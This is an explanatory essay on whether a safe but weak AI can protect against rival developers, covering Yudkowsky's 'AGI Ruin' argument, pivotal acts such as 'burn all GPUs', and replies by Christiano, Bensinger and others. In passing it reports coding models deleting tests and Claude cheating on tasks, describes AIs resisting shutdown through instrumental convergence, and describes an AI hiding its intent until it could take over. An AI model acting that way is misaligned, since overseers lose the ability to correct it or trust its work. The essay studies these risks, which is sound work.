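# Does a safe but weak AI suffice, or must alignment reach systems able to stop rival developers?

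## Safe AI, weak AI and rival developers

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a safe AI must be to protect people from the systems that others build. Suppose a careful company has an AI that answers questions and writes software, has never harmed anyone, and could not do much harm if it tried. A less careful company is a few months behind and plans to build something far stronger. The careful company's AI does not prevent this. Some researchers conclude that everyone stays in danger until somebody can safely run an AI strong enough to stop the less careful company and every company like it. Others expect weaker systems, together with ordinary politics, to provide enough protection.

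The less careful company represents any rival, whether another firm, a government, or a group that steals a finished system. The policy paper *2028* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes the race as one between states and calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's.

### Training, compute and the frontier

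Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers. During pretraining, the network predicts the next word in passages of text, trillions of words in all. After each batch of predictions, the procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, such as repairing faulty code, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

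Training adjusts a model's parameters through an enormous amount of arithmetic. The processing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, which developers link together by the tens of thousands and run for weeks or months. Few organisations can pay for this, and their strongest models at any given time make up the frontier. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so a developer can run many copies at once. A thief who obtains the parameters gets the model without paying for the training. Even without theft, a developer's lead may be short. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued that companies earn back much of the training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

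The nonprofit METR measures frontier models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in the time a human would need. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours, doubling roughly every four months. Stronger models have come out since. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024 and that Claude was now a main source of it, though lines of code are a loose measure of productivity.

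### What alignment asks for

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Training does not guarantee this, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well, which can include behavior nobody wanted. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an essay by a writer from outside the field, gave the example of earlier coding models, which sometimes deleted the tests their code had to pass, which left no failures to report.

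How much alignment is enough depends on the goal. The most ambitious goal is an AI that shares the whole of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, set about the least ambitious in the preamble to "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of 43 reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for mathematical proof of safety or a machine that settles moral dilemmas. On this standard, developers have solved alignment if anyone survives. Yudkowsky set the standard there because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certain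 extinction. He expects that a method that did so could reach a risk under five per cent with little extra work.

The rival problem requires a slightly stricter minimum, that the AI must not kill or disempower humanity while it does its task. A system that left everyone alive but took every important decision away from humans would still fail.

An AI that plans well and has no competing concern for people has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, even without malice. Suppose its goal is to design a better battery. More computers, money and laboratories would help. If somebody switched it off, the battery would never exist, so the people who can switch it off are an obstacle. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. They usually pair it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence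 is compatible with almost any goal, so an AI will not become benevolent merely by being intelligent. The thesis is about which minds are possible. Whether present training methods tend to produce minds with dangerous goals is a separate and contested question.

People who disagree about rivals mostly agree about this danger. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, but his reply to "AGI Ruin", *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), opens by granting that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The physicist Michael Nielsen has a different worry. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the basic hazard is the power superhuman AI would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. If he is right, a strong AI that does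 exactly what its owner asks is also dangerous. He adds that much alignment research brings such systems closer.

### Weak and passively safe systems

A weak AI, in this debate, is one too limited to overpower humanity even if it tried. (Philosophers also use the phrase for AI without a mind.) Such a system is passively safe, meaning that its lack of power makes it harmless whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which does nothing dangerous and doesn't need to be aligned. He contrasts it with the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays stable only while its designers' precautions keep working. A strong, aligned AI would resemble the reactor, since it could kill everyone and only successful alignment would keep it from doing so.

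Nobody has measured where passive safety ends. Yudkowsky's examples of abilities that would put an AI past that point include designing self-replicating molecular machines and getting a person to assemble them, breaking into enough computers to build a smarter successor, and manipulating people through any channel of communication. Whether an AI can do these things depends on its surroundings as well as its own skill. Better computer security would make break-ins harder, so a system that is passively safe in one world might not be in another.

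In a written conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out how capable an AI could be before it became dangerous. Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build systems far better than people at understanding the world, or at proving theorems, but much less inclined to act on the world. Yudkowsky allowed that a system with the general ability of a dull person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

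That worry rests on a belief that AI systems gain useful and dangerous abilities together. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system trained to drive red cars. What it learns about steering and braking will work just as well in a blue car, so a developer can hope to make it refuse to drive blue cars but cannot remove its ability to do so. Similarly, he argued, people design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Ngo answered that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already manage a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed this to a great many memorised shallow patterns and doubted that merely enlarging such a model would produce a true AGI.

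In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team assessed Yudkowsky's list, and the claim that abilities spread beyond their intended scope was among those they accepted most readily. Experience since then supports it less well. As *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* points out, companies now spend billions of dollars on reinforcement learning tasks for particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. Readers of the essay objected that specialised training puts a model only a little ahead of the general frontier, and that successive generations improve across most subjects at once, so that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. One of them added that software engineering and AI research are just the skills a cautious developer would have wanted to hold back. Neither side had figures for how much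 of a gain in one skill carries over to others, though the laboratories presumably do. The claim that abilities cannot be separated at all looks too strong, but it may still be true that nobody knows how to build a system that excels at one demanding kind of work and is weak at all related work.

### How the question took shape

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, reasoned that an AI for bounded tasks needs only bounded abilities, and that developers should prefer a system that never searches for dangerous plans to one that finds and rejects them. He expected the restriction to be hard to impose. Greater power helps with nearly every task, so the pull toward it would arise throughout the system, and a general AI has no separate module for thinking about cars that an engineer could make weaker than its module for planes. A companion page, *Task AGI*, contrasts an AI that carries out limited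 orders and can consult its users along the way with a "Sovereign" that pursues long-term ends on its own. The page calls even the first, easier option "insanely difficult", one step below impossibly difficult. People who control an obedient and powerful machine also face a continuing temptation to misuse it, a problem that a Sovereign mostly avoids.

A limited AI in this sense can still be powerful, because its limit is set by what the task requires, and the tasks MIRI had in mind were large. In its strategy update of December that year, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. To get there, humanity would first need to end the "acute risk period", when AI threatens an existential catastrophe, and then have a stable period in which to think. MIRI thought that ending the acute risk period would probably take some powerful new technology, and that the likeliest way to get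 it soon enough was an AI that could help develop it. It therefore recommended a "minimal aligned AGI", with the least capability that would do the job. Some readers thought this meant a "minimally aligned" AI, on which developers would do as little safety work as possible, so MIRI added a note to say that it didn't.

The argument about rivals became public in late 2021. On 11 November MIRI (2021) published the transcript of a group chat about AGI that Yudkowsky had held in September, and on 22 November it published his debate with Christiano on how fast AI would advance. The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In a conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he wanted to align the AI that performs a pivotal act, a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing others from building an unaligned AI. Ngo asked whether speeding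 up alignment research might be such an act. Yudkowsky thought this would take a more dangerous kind of AI than some alternatives, and Ngo replied that this seemed to be a crux for him.

In the group chat, Yudkowsky also said that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop the next group from building a lethal AI soon afterwards. He called this a technical difficulty, because he thought nobody could align a system strong enough to stop that group. An anonymous participant said that it sounded to them like a failure of humanity to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that he was taking as given the levels of cooperation that were even remotely plausible. Much of the later dispute is about whether he set those levels too low.

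Replies to "AGI Ruin" (June 2022) appeared within months. Christiano agreed that keeping everyone from building powerful AI is a hard political problem, but he rejected the search for a single decisive act. The DeepMind researchers disagreed about whether weak systems could suffice, and one suggested that narrow AI might help people cooperate. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many people and institutions might bring about the same change in many steps, with less extreme risk.

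By 2023 MIRI had turned to policy, with an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people as its first objective. The 2026 reappraisal of "AGI Ruin" concluded that four years of progress had favoured Christiano's expectations over Yudkowsky's, and that much of Yudkowsky's case relied on undefined words such as "powerful". That criticism is central here because the question is how powerful an AI has to be. Staff at the leading companies had also taken up the problem of developers racing one another. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them had signed a public statement on slowing the pace of AI, 267 without giving their names, according to the copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

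## The argument that a safe but weak AI is not enough

Yudkowsky never set out his case against relying on weak AI as a single proof. He scattered the steps over points 4 to 7 and 9 to 11 of "AGI Ruin", a list that he himself called poorly organized. In order, they come to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Several actors will become able to build an AI that could destroy the world.
2. One developer's restraint does not stop the others, and neither does its possession of a safe, weak AI.
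3. Stopping them takes a very large action.
4. No AI that is safe because it is weak can carry out that action, or give people the means to carry it out.
5. People cannot carry it out without AI.
6. So, if humanity is to survive, alignment must hold for a system that could kill everyone.

### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky defends premise 1 by arguing that "GPUs are everywhere" and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. As hardware and know-how spread, weaker actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build a lethal AI. He guessed that five more actors would reach that point within two years of the first. In his view, even if every powerful actor held back together, they would only buy time. The danger would go away only if progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

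Premise 2 comes from his complaint about the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, or "safe-vs-useful". People keep asking him why developers don't just use AI for some modest purpose that seems safe. He answers that sometimes the purpose turns out to need powerful thinking that is not passively safe. More often the purpose is harmless, but sticking to it "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". He chose Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, because he thought its leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety. Elsewhere in the list he gives the interval as one, two or three years, so the six months is not a forecast. His case needs only that rivals catch up before people can arrange some other protection.

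In point 6, he says how large the necessary action must be (premise 3). While only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act "strong enough to flip the gameboard". His usual example is to burn all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this and that it is a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would help anyone align a system that could shut down every GPU on Earth. He finds that many clever ideas fail this test, because the system either could not do anything so powerful or could but would not be easy to align.

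To support premise 4, he observes that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", something that a passively safe AI could do to stop all rivals and that people could not simply do today. His explanation is that the rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Anyone who cannot beat them now must therefore rely on an AI that can work out things they were not close to working out themselves, and he thinks such an AI is no longer harmless. As an example of what a weak system could do, he imagines GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He grants that this would be "cool", but it would not stop Facebook's laboratory, or an open-source group a year later if somebody did stop Facebook.

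Premise 5 comes from a parenthesis in the same passage, where he writes that you can't solve the problem right now because you face opponents on roughly your own level. The conclusion is his point 9, that the builders of a safe system would have to run it in conditions where it could kill everybody or make itself more dangerous, and must have successfully designed it to do neither.

### How the steps fit together

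Whoever stops the rivals must do so without AI, with a weak AI or with a strong one. Premise 5 rules out the first option and premise 4 the second, which leaves a strong AI. Using it to prevent a catastrophe would itself cause one unless its developers had aligned it at least well enough that it does not kill or disempower people.

The conclusion therefore depends on premises 1, 4 and 5. If only one careful actor could ever build a lethal AI, there would be no rivals to stop. If a weak AI could stop them, or if people could do it through treaties or control of the chip supply, nobody would need to run a dangerous system. Premise 2 is redundant because it follows from premises 4 and 5. A developer that holds back is a case of people acting without AI. Premise 3 supports premises 4 and 5, because the larger the necessary action, the less likely a weak AI or people on their own could manage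 it. If many modest measures could add up to enough protection, premise 3 would give little support to premises 4 and 5.

Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one actor able to build a lethal AI will build it and fail to align it, and that this AI would kill people or take control from them. Instrumental convergence is his reason for expecting it to kill people.

Almost all of the argument's claims are factual, and he supports the premises unevenly. Premise 1 rests on visible trends in chips and published research. Premise 4 is partly a matter of definition, since "weak" means unable to overpower humanity, but how much power it takes to stop rivals is a fact about the world. A small community's failure to find a pivotal weak act is only slight evidence for the flat statement that "There are no pivotal weak acts." Premise 5 has the least support relative to how much depends on it. He offers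 only the parenthesis and the remarks in point 4 about chips being everywhere.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which collects the views of eight researchers, shows the same dependence. One agreed that narrow AI is insufficient "assuming" that the world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI. Another agreed that the builders would have to operate in a dangerous regime if narrow AI is insufficient. Yudkowsky's claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four claims the researchers disputed most. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but disagreed that a few actors would do so through one discrete, unilateral action. They had no common answer to the question behind premise 5, and listed as open whether global cooperation is so hard that AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

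Premise 4 was already in dispute before the list came out. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed Shah's draft summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. Ngo had suggested using narrow AI to speed up alignment research, and Yudkowsky would not accept Shah calling this idea even plausible. He said that work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however the AI does it, and that wanting a safely weak system for it is "asking for nonwet water". He also saw little gain in an AI that only states plans for people to carry out, because plans powerful enough to save the world are dangerous in human hands too, and an AI that produces only feeble plans is useless.

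Ngo said that he had in mind any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, and pointed out that humans are general intelligences too. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects need the dangerous kind of reasoning, in which the planner forecasts consequences and searches for ways around obstacles. But he thought partial safeguards could raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal, perhaps past the level that a pivotal act requires. If he is right, imperfect methods could be enough to manage a system that is strong enough to be useful. Yudkowsky's explanation does not rule this out, because it shows that the system must be powerful but not that it would become lethal before it could carry out a pivotal act.

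### Bensinger's version

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the argument for AGI ruin, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which he offered as his own attempt and not as the view of his colleagues. He argues for a more sweeping conclusion than the one above, that early "STEM-level" AGI will very likely kill all humans. By "STEM-level" he means AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do.

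In his first premise, Bensinger claims that such systems will behave as if they had goals (1a), and that instrumental convergence will lead them to kill everyone if they get an easy and reliable chance (1b). If the technology spreads widely, the least informed and least careful people in the world will therefore end up running lethal systems. The obvious use for an AGI in that situation is to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world. He thinks doing this safely looks very difficult (1c), because he sees no obvious way to keep dangerous strategies out of a system that capable. He expects even the most safety-conscious developers to fail without a breakthrough.

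A reader objected that 1b assumes too much, because an AI that depends on human industry to keep running would have no reason to kill people until it could replace everything they do for it. This dependence would mostly delay the danger rather than remove it, but a delay matters when the argument is about who builds powerful AI first.

Bensinger states some things that Yudkowsky leaves implicit. He separately claims that if many developers can build a dangerous AGI, some will. He also thinks this ability would spread within months or a few years. As evidence, he notes that other groups did not need ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which is only loose support for a claim about months. He supports premise 4 with more than the lack of examples. He believes, though he gives no derivation, that the easiest pivotal acts are somewhat harder than the easiest ways for a misaligned AGI to seize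 power. If so, any AI that can stop rivals can also take over, and a safeguard that keeps an AI too weak to take over would also leave it too weak to stop them.

Bensinger treats premise 5 more carefully than Yudkowsky does. He repeatedly makes an exception for a global ban with heavy enforcement, or any other way to limit the spread of AGI without AGI's help. Another reader asked why human scientists, who are STEM-level themselves, can't already perform a pivotal act. Bensinger answered that people could probably develop the necessary technology, such as molecular-scale machines, by themselves, and that they should put a lot of resources into trying. He saw the obstacle as time, because he expected misaligned AGI to arrive first.

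### From safe training to dangerous use

Yudkowsky argues in points 10 and 11 that it is risky for developers to train a system to behave well while it is harmless and then let it grow. Someone who accepts the conclusion might hope that this would be an easy way to satisfy it.

Training corrects a model by scoring what it does. Developers cannot correct lethal behavior this way, because they would have to let the AI kill people before marking the result as bad. So they must train in conditions where even an unaligned system poses no threat, and the good behavior has to carry over to conditions that were absent from training, a change called a distributional shift.

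Cost creates a similar gap. A laboratory can run millions of attempts at a computer game, but it cannot run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, or a thousand at burning all GPUs, since "people will notice". The ability to do such a task must therefore also carry over from cheaper, safer ones. A system with that ability has options that its training never covered, and its alignment must hold for those options too.

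In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disputes the size of the gap. He sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require one big transfer from low intelligence to high, because developers would keep training as intelligence gradually rises, so each step would be small. They also wouldn't need to train AI on a million attempts at nanotechnology. Early systems would train on small tasks with quick feedback, and people would combine those abilities in large collaborative projects that AI would gradually take over. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first try that matters, but he thinks researchers can learn about it beforehand, since they can already build and study toy versions of alignment failures. He also worries that nothing will force companies to solve alignment in time, because they can sell useful AI without solving it.

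In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, distinguish "Before", when the AI could not kill everyone if it tried, from "After", when it could. In supporting material quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the problem to making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. Trying him out as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat him up, and abusing pretend powers is very different from having the option to order the army to intimidate parliament. A commenter in the same discussion answers Christiano directly, saying that people still have to generalize from Before to After, however smoothly AI moves between them.

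An alignment researcher replied that there will be no single decisive day. He expected successive models to do longer and more independent work in the real world, where any tendency to act covertly would lead to increasingly large, visible failures well before one that kills everybody. A disaster could arrive without warning, he argued, only if a model cared about nothing but taking over, identified with its successors, and waited several generations for one of them to act. He thought it more likely that people would have many chances to prevent disaster and fail each time. His opponents answered that developers can fix every failure they see and still miss the one that matters, because a real chance to take over is hard to simulate in a test, and developers can't try again if a model succeeds in taking over.

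Neither side has refuted the other's point. Gradual training makes each change in ability small and gives researchers more failures to learn from. But an AI that is waiting until it can win has no reason to act differently before then, so its incentives can still change sharply. The dispute therefore depends on how likely training is to produce such an AI, and the participants mostly offered intuitions about that. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces this disagreement, and several others between them, to how fast each expects AI to advance.

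*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay by a critic who takes AI takeover seriously, argues that developers need only an AI they can trust with research tasks lasting about a year. That AI would build a slightly more capable, trustworthy successor, which would do the same, so no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the essay responds to, argues that only an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses could solve alignment, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving it. A reader of the essay also objected that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where cheating is fairly easy to catch, and that a dishonest contribution to alignment research would be much harder to spot. The critic conceded that agents might already be misaligned by the time they can do hard research.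 The plan depends on the first AI being trustworthy, and the essay gives some reasons to hope it would be but less evidence.

If Christiano and these critics are right, aligning a dangerously capable AI is easier than Yudkowsky thinks. Even so, a safe but weak AI would not be enough, because a developer who advanced in many small steps would still end up running a system that could kill everyone.

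### What the conclusion leaves open

The argument doesn't imply that a single developer should act against the rest, though readers often take it that way. Its conclusion is about what a system must be like if somebody uses it to stop rivals, and that somebody could be a company, a government or an alliance of many states. Yudkowsky's phrase for the number of actors with AGI is "few or one". The critical review accepts the technical point without assuming a lone actor. It agrees that defending against unaligned AI would require an aligned and very capable AI, but it uses the term "AI defense system" for a defense that could take many shapes. Whether any one developer may impose such a system on everybody else is a moral and political question, and premises about chips and rival laboratories do little to settle it.

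The other claim is that alignment at this level is infeasible. Yudkowsky thinks people are not on course to achieve it, but his reasons are the separate difficulties in the rest of "AGI Ruin". He denies that it is impossible in principle, writing that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". Bensinger's point 1c puts the need for a strong AI and the difficulty of aligning one into a single step, so it is easy to take them for one claim. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can accept every premise of the argument that a weak AI is not enough, and conclude that a careful developer should go ahead and build a strong one.

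For someone who thinks alignment is out of reach, the same argument supports stopping AI development. In a comment on the critical review that is evidently his, Yudkowsky says that nobody can solve the problem by adjusting passively safe systems and hoping that their behavior generalizes to dangerous levels. He advises humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and raise human intelligence before trying again. MIRI's turn toward an international agreement is in the same spirit. The advice can work only if people can hold back every rival for long enough without a strong AI, and according to premise 5 they cannot.

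## What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, now also on LessWrong, uses the phrase for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, either by securing a win for humanity or by drastically raising the probability of one. Few people used the phrase until about 2020. It spread when MIRI published its conversations in late 2021, and many readers picked up the meaning from context.

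Until November 2021 the definition covered any event that decided the outcome, good or bad, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as pivotal. Bensinger found this confusing because people around him used "pivotal act" only for ways of saving the world. His answer to a question like "what's the easiest pivotal act?" would also differ greatly between the two meanings, since destroying the world looked far easier to him than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, he rewrote the page on 16 November to call disasters "existential catastrophes" and to use "astronomically significant events" for disasters and pivotal acts together. Anything written before then may use "pivotal" in either sense.

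### A guarded term

Yudkowsky labelled "pivotal act" a guarded term, asking people not to stretch it because he thought they would be tempted to. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety. A paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment is much easier to write than one on controlling something smarter than its makers. An applicant can still argue that it is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but unemployment among truckers is one influence among many on the world economy, so the paper will hardly change the odds of survival.

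Arbital's advice is to look for the step where a proposal becomes one of many inputs into a large pool of good things. Yudkowsky conceded that people wouldn't need such rules if they could calculate how much each project improves humanity's chances, but he thought that unlikely. The strict definition is a substitute for that calculation.

### Cards, proofs and uploaded researchers

He compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far smarter than people, and they are red if things go well and black if they go badly. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. The deck also contains ordinary products, such as chess programs and voice assistants, and a safe, weak AI is one of these ordinary cards. Companies may sell voice assistants long before anyone builds a superintelligence, but selling them takes no aces out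 of the deck.

A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that slowed the dealing by one per cent would not be pivotal. Nor would a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, although Yudkowsky calls that gain highly desirable. A joker that kept all aces from ever appearing would matter enormously but would not necessarily be good.

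He applied the same standard to an AI that its builders have confined as tightly as they can. They give it a theorem chosen in advance, and it can reply only with a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. A program checks the proof and then throws it away. People learn only that the theorem is provable, so the AI has almost no means of influencing them. But learning that certain theorems are provable offers no obvious way to save the world. The oracle would help mathematics, which helps alignment research, but many other things help alignment research too. According to Arbital, MIRI would make the oracle a research priority if somebody thought of a use that put humanity on a direct path to winning.

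In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform a pivotal act, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. A shallow system that had memorised a huge number of proof patterns might then be enough. He thought an AI could be impressive without being dangerous, but that no task within reach of such a shallow system would save anyone.

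Yudkowsky's positive example is an AI that can build molecular machines but that its developers have kept from modelling human minds in detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each of them more than eight hundred years to think in one calendar month. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but he counts the upload as pivotal because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. It also passes the pool test, since there would be no uploads without the AI.

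It is unclear whether anyone could do this in time. One objection is that developers able to run human minds that fast would already have AI beyond human level, so the danger would have arrived first. A defender suggested that a second limited AI could design the very fast computers required, but thought it would be harder to get a limited AI to do the neuroscience well.

Arbital lists other cases with less explanation. Raising human intelligence could be pivotal if the best enhanced people became clearly smarter than anyone without enhancement. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal, since neither helps with alignment. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case, and the closest on the list to stopping rivals by political means.

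In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" in a narrower sense, only for acts that stop rivals, and MIRI summarises his discussion with Ngo in similar terms. Uploading researchers or enhancing human intelligence would be pivotal in the broad sense without directly stopping anyone. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts is about the narrow sense, so a weak AI that greatly raised human intelligence would not refute it unless the enhanced people could then stop the rivals.

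### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's GPU example, as he described it to Ngo, was self-replicating machines, released into the open air, that would melt GPUs and nothing else. He doesn't advocate this, because the machines would have to find GPUs throughout the complicated outside world, and getting them to do that safely would take far more alignment work than necessary. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not say what it was.

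He used the example of burning GPUs because he believed that every act that would work lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people treat as respectable. If the idea outrages someone, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't plan to do it. The example is meant to convey how shocking such an act would look and how powerful it must be. He noted that the example has to overestimate the power needed, because otherwise it would be the smallest sufficient act and he would have to defend it.

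Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at this estimate. He has also not disclosed the easier act, so nobody else can check how far the real requirement falls below his estimate.

Commenters also pointed out that melting the world's GPUs would not be enough, because factories would make more. Yudkowsky's fuller version addresses this by having the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the restriction. A critic replied that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers would study the machines and find designs the machines failed to recognise. The answer was that further moves might be needed, but whoever had such machines could make them. On this account, the pivotal act is continuing enforcement, which starts with melting the existing chips.

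### Delays and small gains

Yudkowsky said that destroying every chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient for AGI. The person who had raised the case disagreed. If AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, he argued, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. After Bensinger revised the definition, he thought the act would qualify as borderline.

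By the same reasoning, an act that gains five years could save everyone if alignment researchers need four more, but it does little good if they need fifty, unless people use the time to arrange a longer delay. In a later discussion of the term, one participant suggested that a delay can be pivotal when it comes with a second plan for turning those years into a lasting solution. Another agreed, and added that people who used the phrase for mere delays had usually not thought about needing a second plan. Yudkowsky's own examples avoid the problem by allowing a delay of whatever length is necessary.

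An act doesn't have to buy a lot of time to be pivotal, because the definition concerns the odds of a good outcome, and time matters only as far as it changes them. One commenter argued that a pivotal act must buy a lot of time, and another replied with the example of the uploaded researchers, who might not solve alignment in the time they had. Shutting down every competing project, which is what many people mean by "pivotal act", doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because those who did it could then come under pressure to launch a badly designed AI of their own.

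A one-point gain in the odds is not pivotal, as the card deck shows, but it is still important. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about eighty million lives on average. Arbital gives no threshold for a drastic gain, and it classifies cards only individually, so it doesn't cover the combined effect of forty one-point cards.

### Takeovers, processes and defense systems

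Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, argues that "pivotal act" has a much more specific meaning than using AGI to take over the world, though many people hear it as a euphemism for that. He gives an example, involving "omniscient" machine learning researchers, in which no single body has control. The definition supports him, since it covers acts such as enhancing human intelligence, which puts nobody in charge. Acts that stop rival developers are closer to a takeover. One sceptic argued that any act worthy of the name would require the AI team to become a world government, and this has some force because a ban on GPUs would need continued enforcement.

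Critch's pivotal process differs from a pivotal act because many institutions carry out the change. A reader remarked that the number of steps can't be the difference, since anyone can describe a series of actions as one long action. The definition of a pivotal act doesn't specify the number of actors either, so some pivotal processes would meet it.

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, prefers her own term, "AI defense system", to "pivotal act". She thinks "pivotal act" is loaded with assumptions and likely to turn a technical discussion into a fruitless political one. She also thinks examples like melting GPUs presuppose a particular approach to alignment, in which the AI accepts correction and does limited tasks for its operators. She has more hope for AI that learns human values. Her term also suits a protection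 that must last for years, which "act" does not suggest.

### Whether the word helps

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, wrote a short defense of the strict usage. He had noticed people calling anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades a pivotal act, and he thought that anyone arguing with MIRI's circle should first read the full definition. He had complaints about the definition and described himself as confused about the strategy. But he valued the requirement that humanity somehow get out of the period of acute risk. Many plans sound helpful but would not achieve this even if people carried out all of them. He said that someone who dislikes the concept should stop using the phrase rather than weaken its meaning.

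Some readers objected to guarding the term's meaning. One thought that Yudkowsky had no standing to declare a usage discourteous, and suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page describes were half a dozen people at MIRI. Another said that a phrase as catchy as "pivotal act" invites exaggeration, and that a duller one, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection.

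Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, suggested dropping the phrase altogether. He argued that it introduces an artificial discontinuity into the range of possible actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones, while safety in complex systems mostly comes from other measures. A squad of soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make nuclear plants safe with many layers of protection that keep one failure from spreading. He also thought that calling some acts pivotal leads people to divide AI systems into those "strong" enough to perform them and those that are "weak", and safety tools into those that are useful on strong systems and those that are useless, even though capability comes in degrees. If he is right, asking whether a weak AI suffices already assumes part of Yudkowsky's answer.

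Bensinger replied that these objections were too general. A rule that complex problems are rarely solved by a single decisive action doesn't show whether AGI is an exception, and people who rely on it too heavily will die if it is. Kulveit had challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Bensinger thought this was weak evidence because AGI would be a new kind of event. He expected humanity to die unless it used some new technology to stop AGI from spreading. He thought that naming a specific act only makes the difficulty visible, while vague plans look hopeful because nobody has worked through them.

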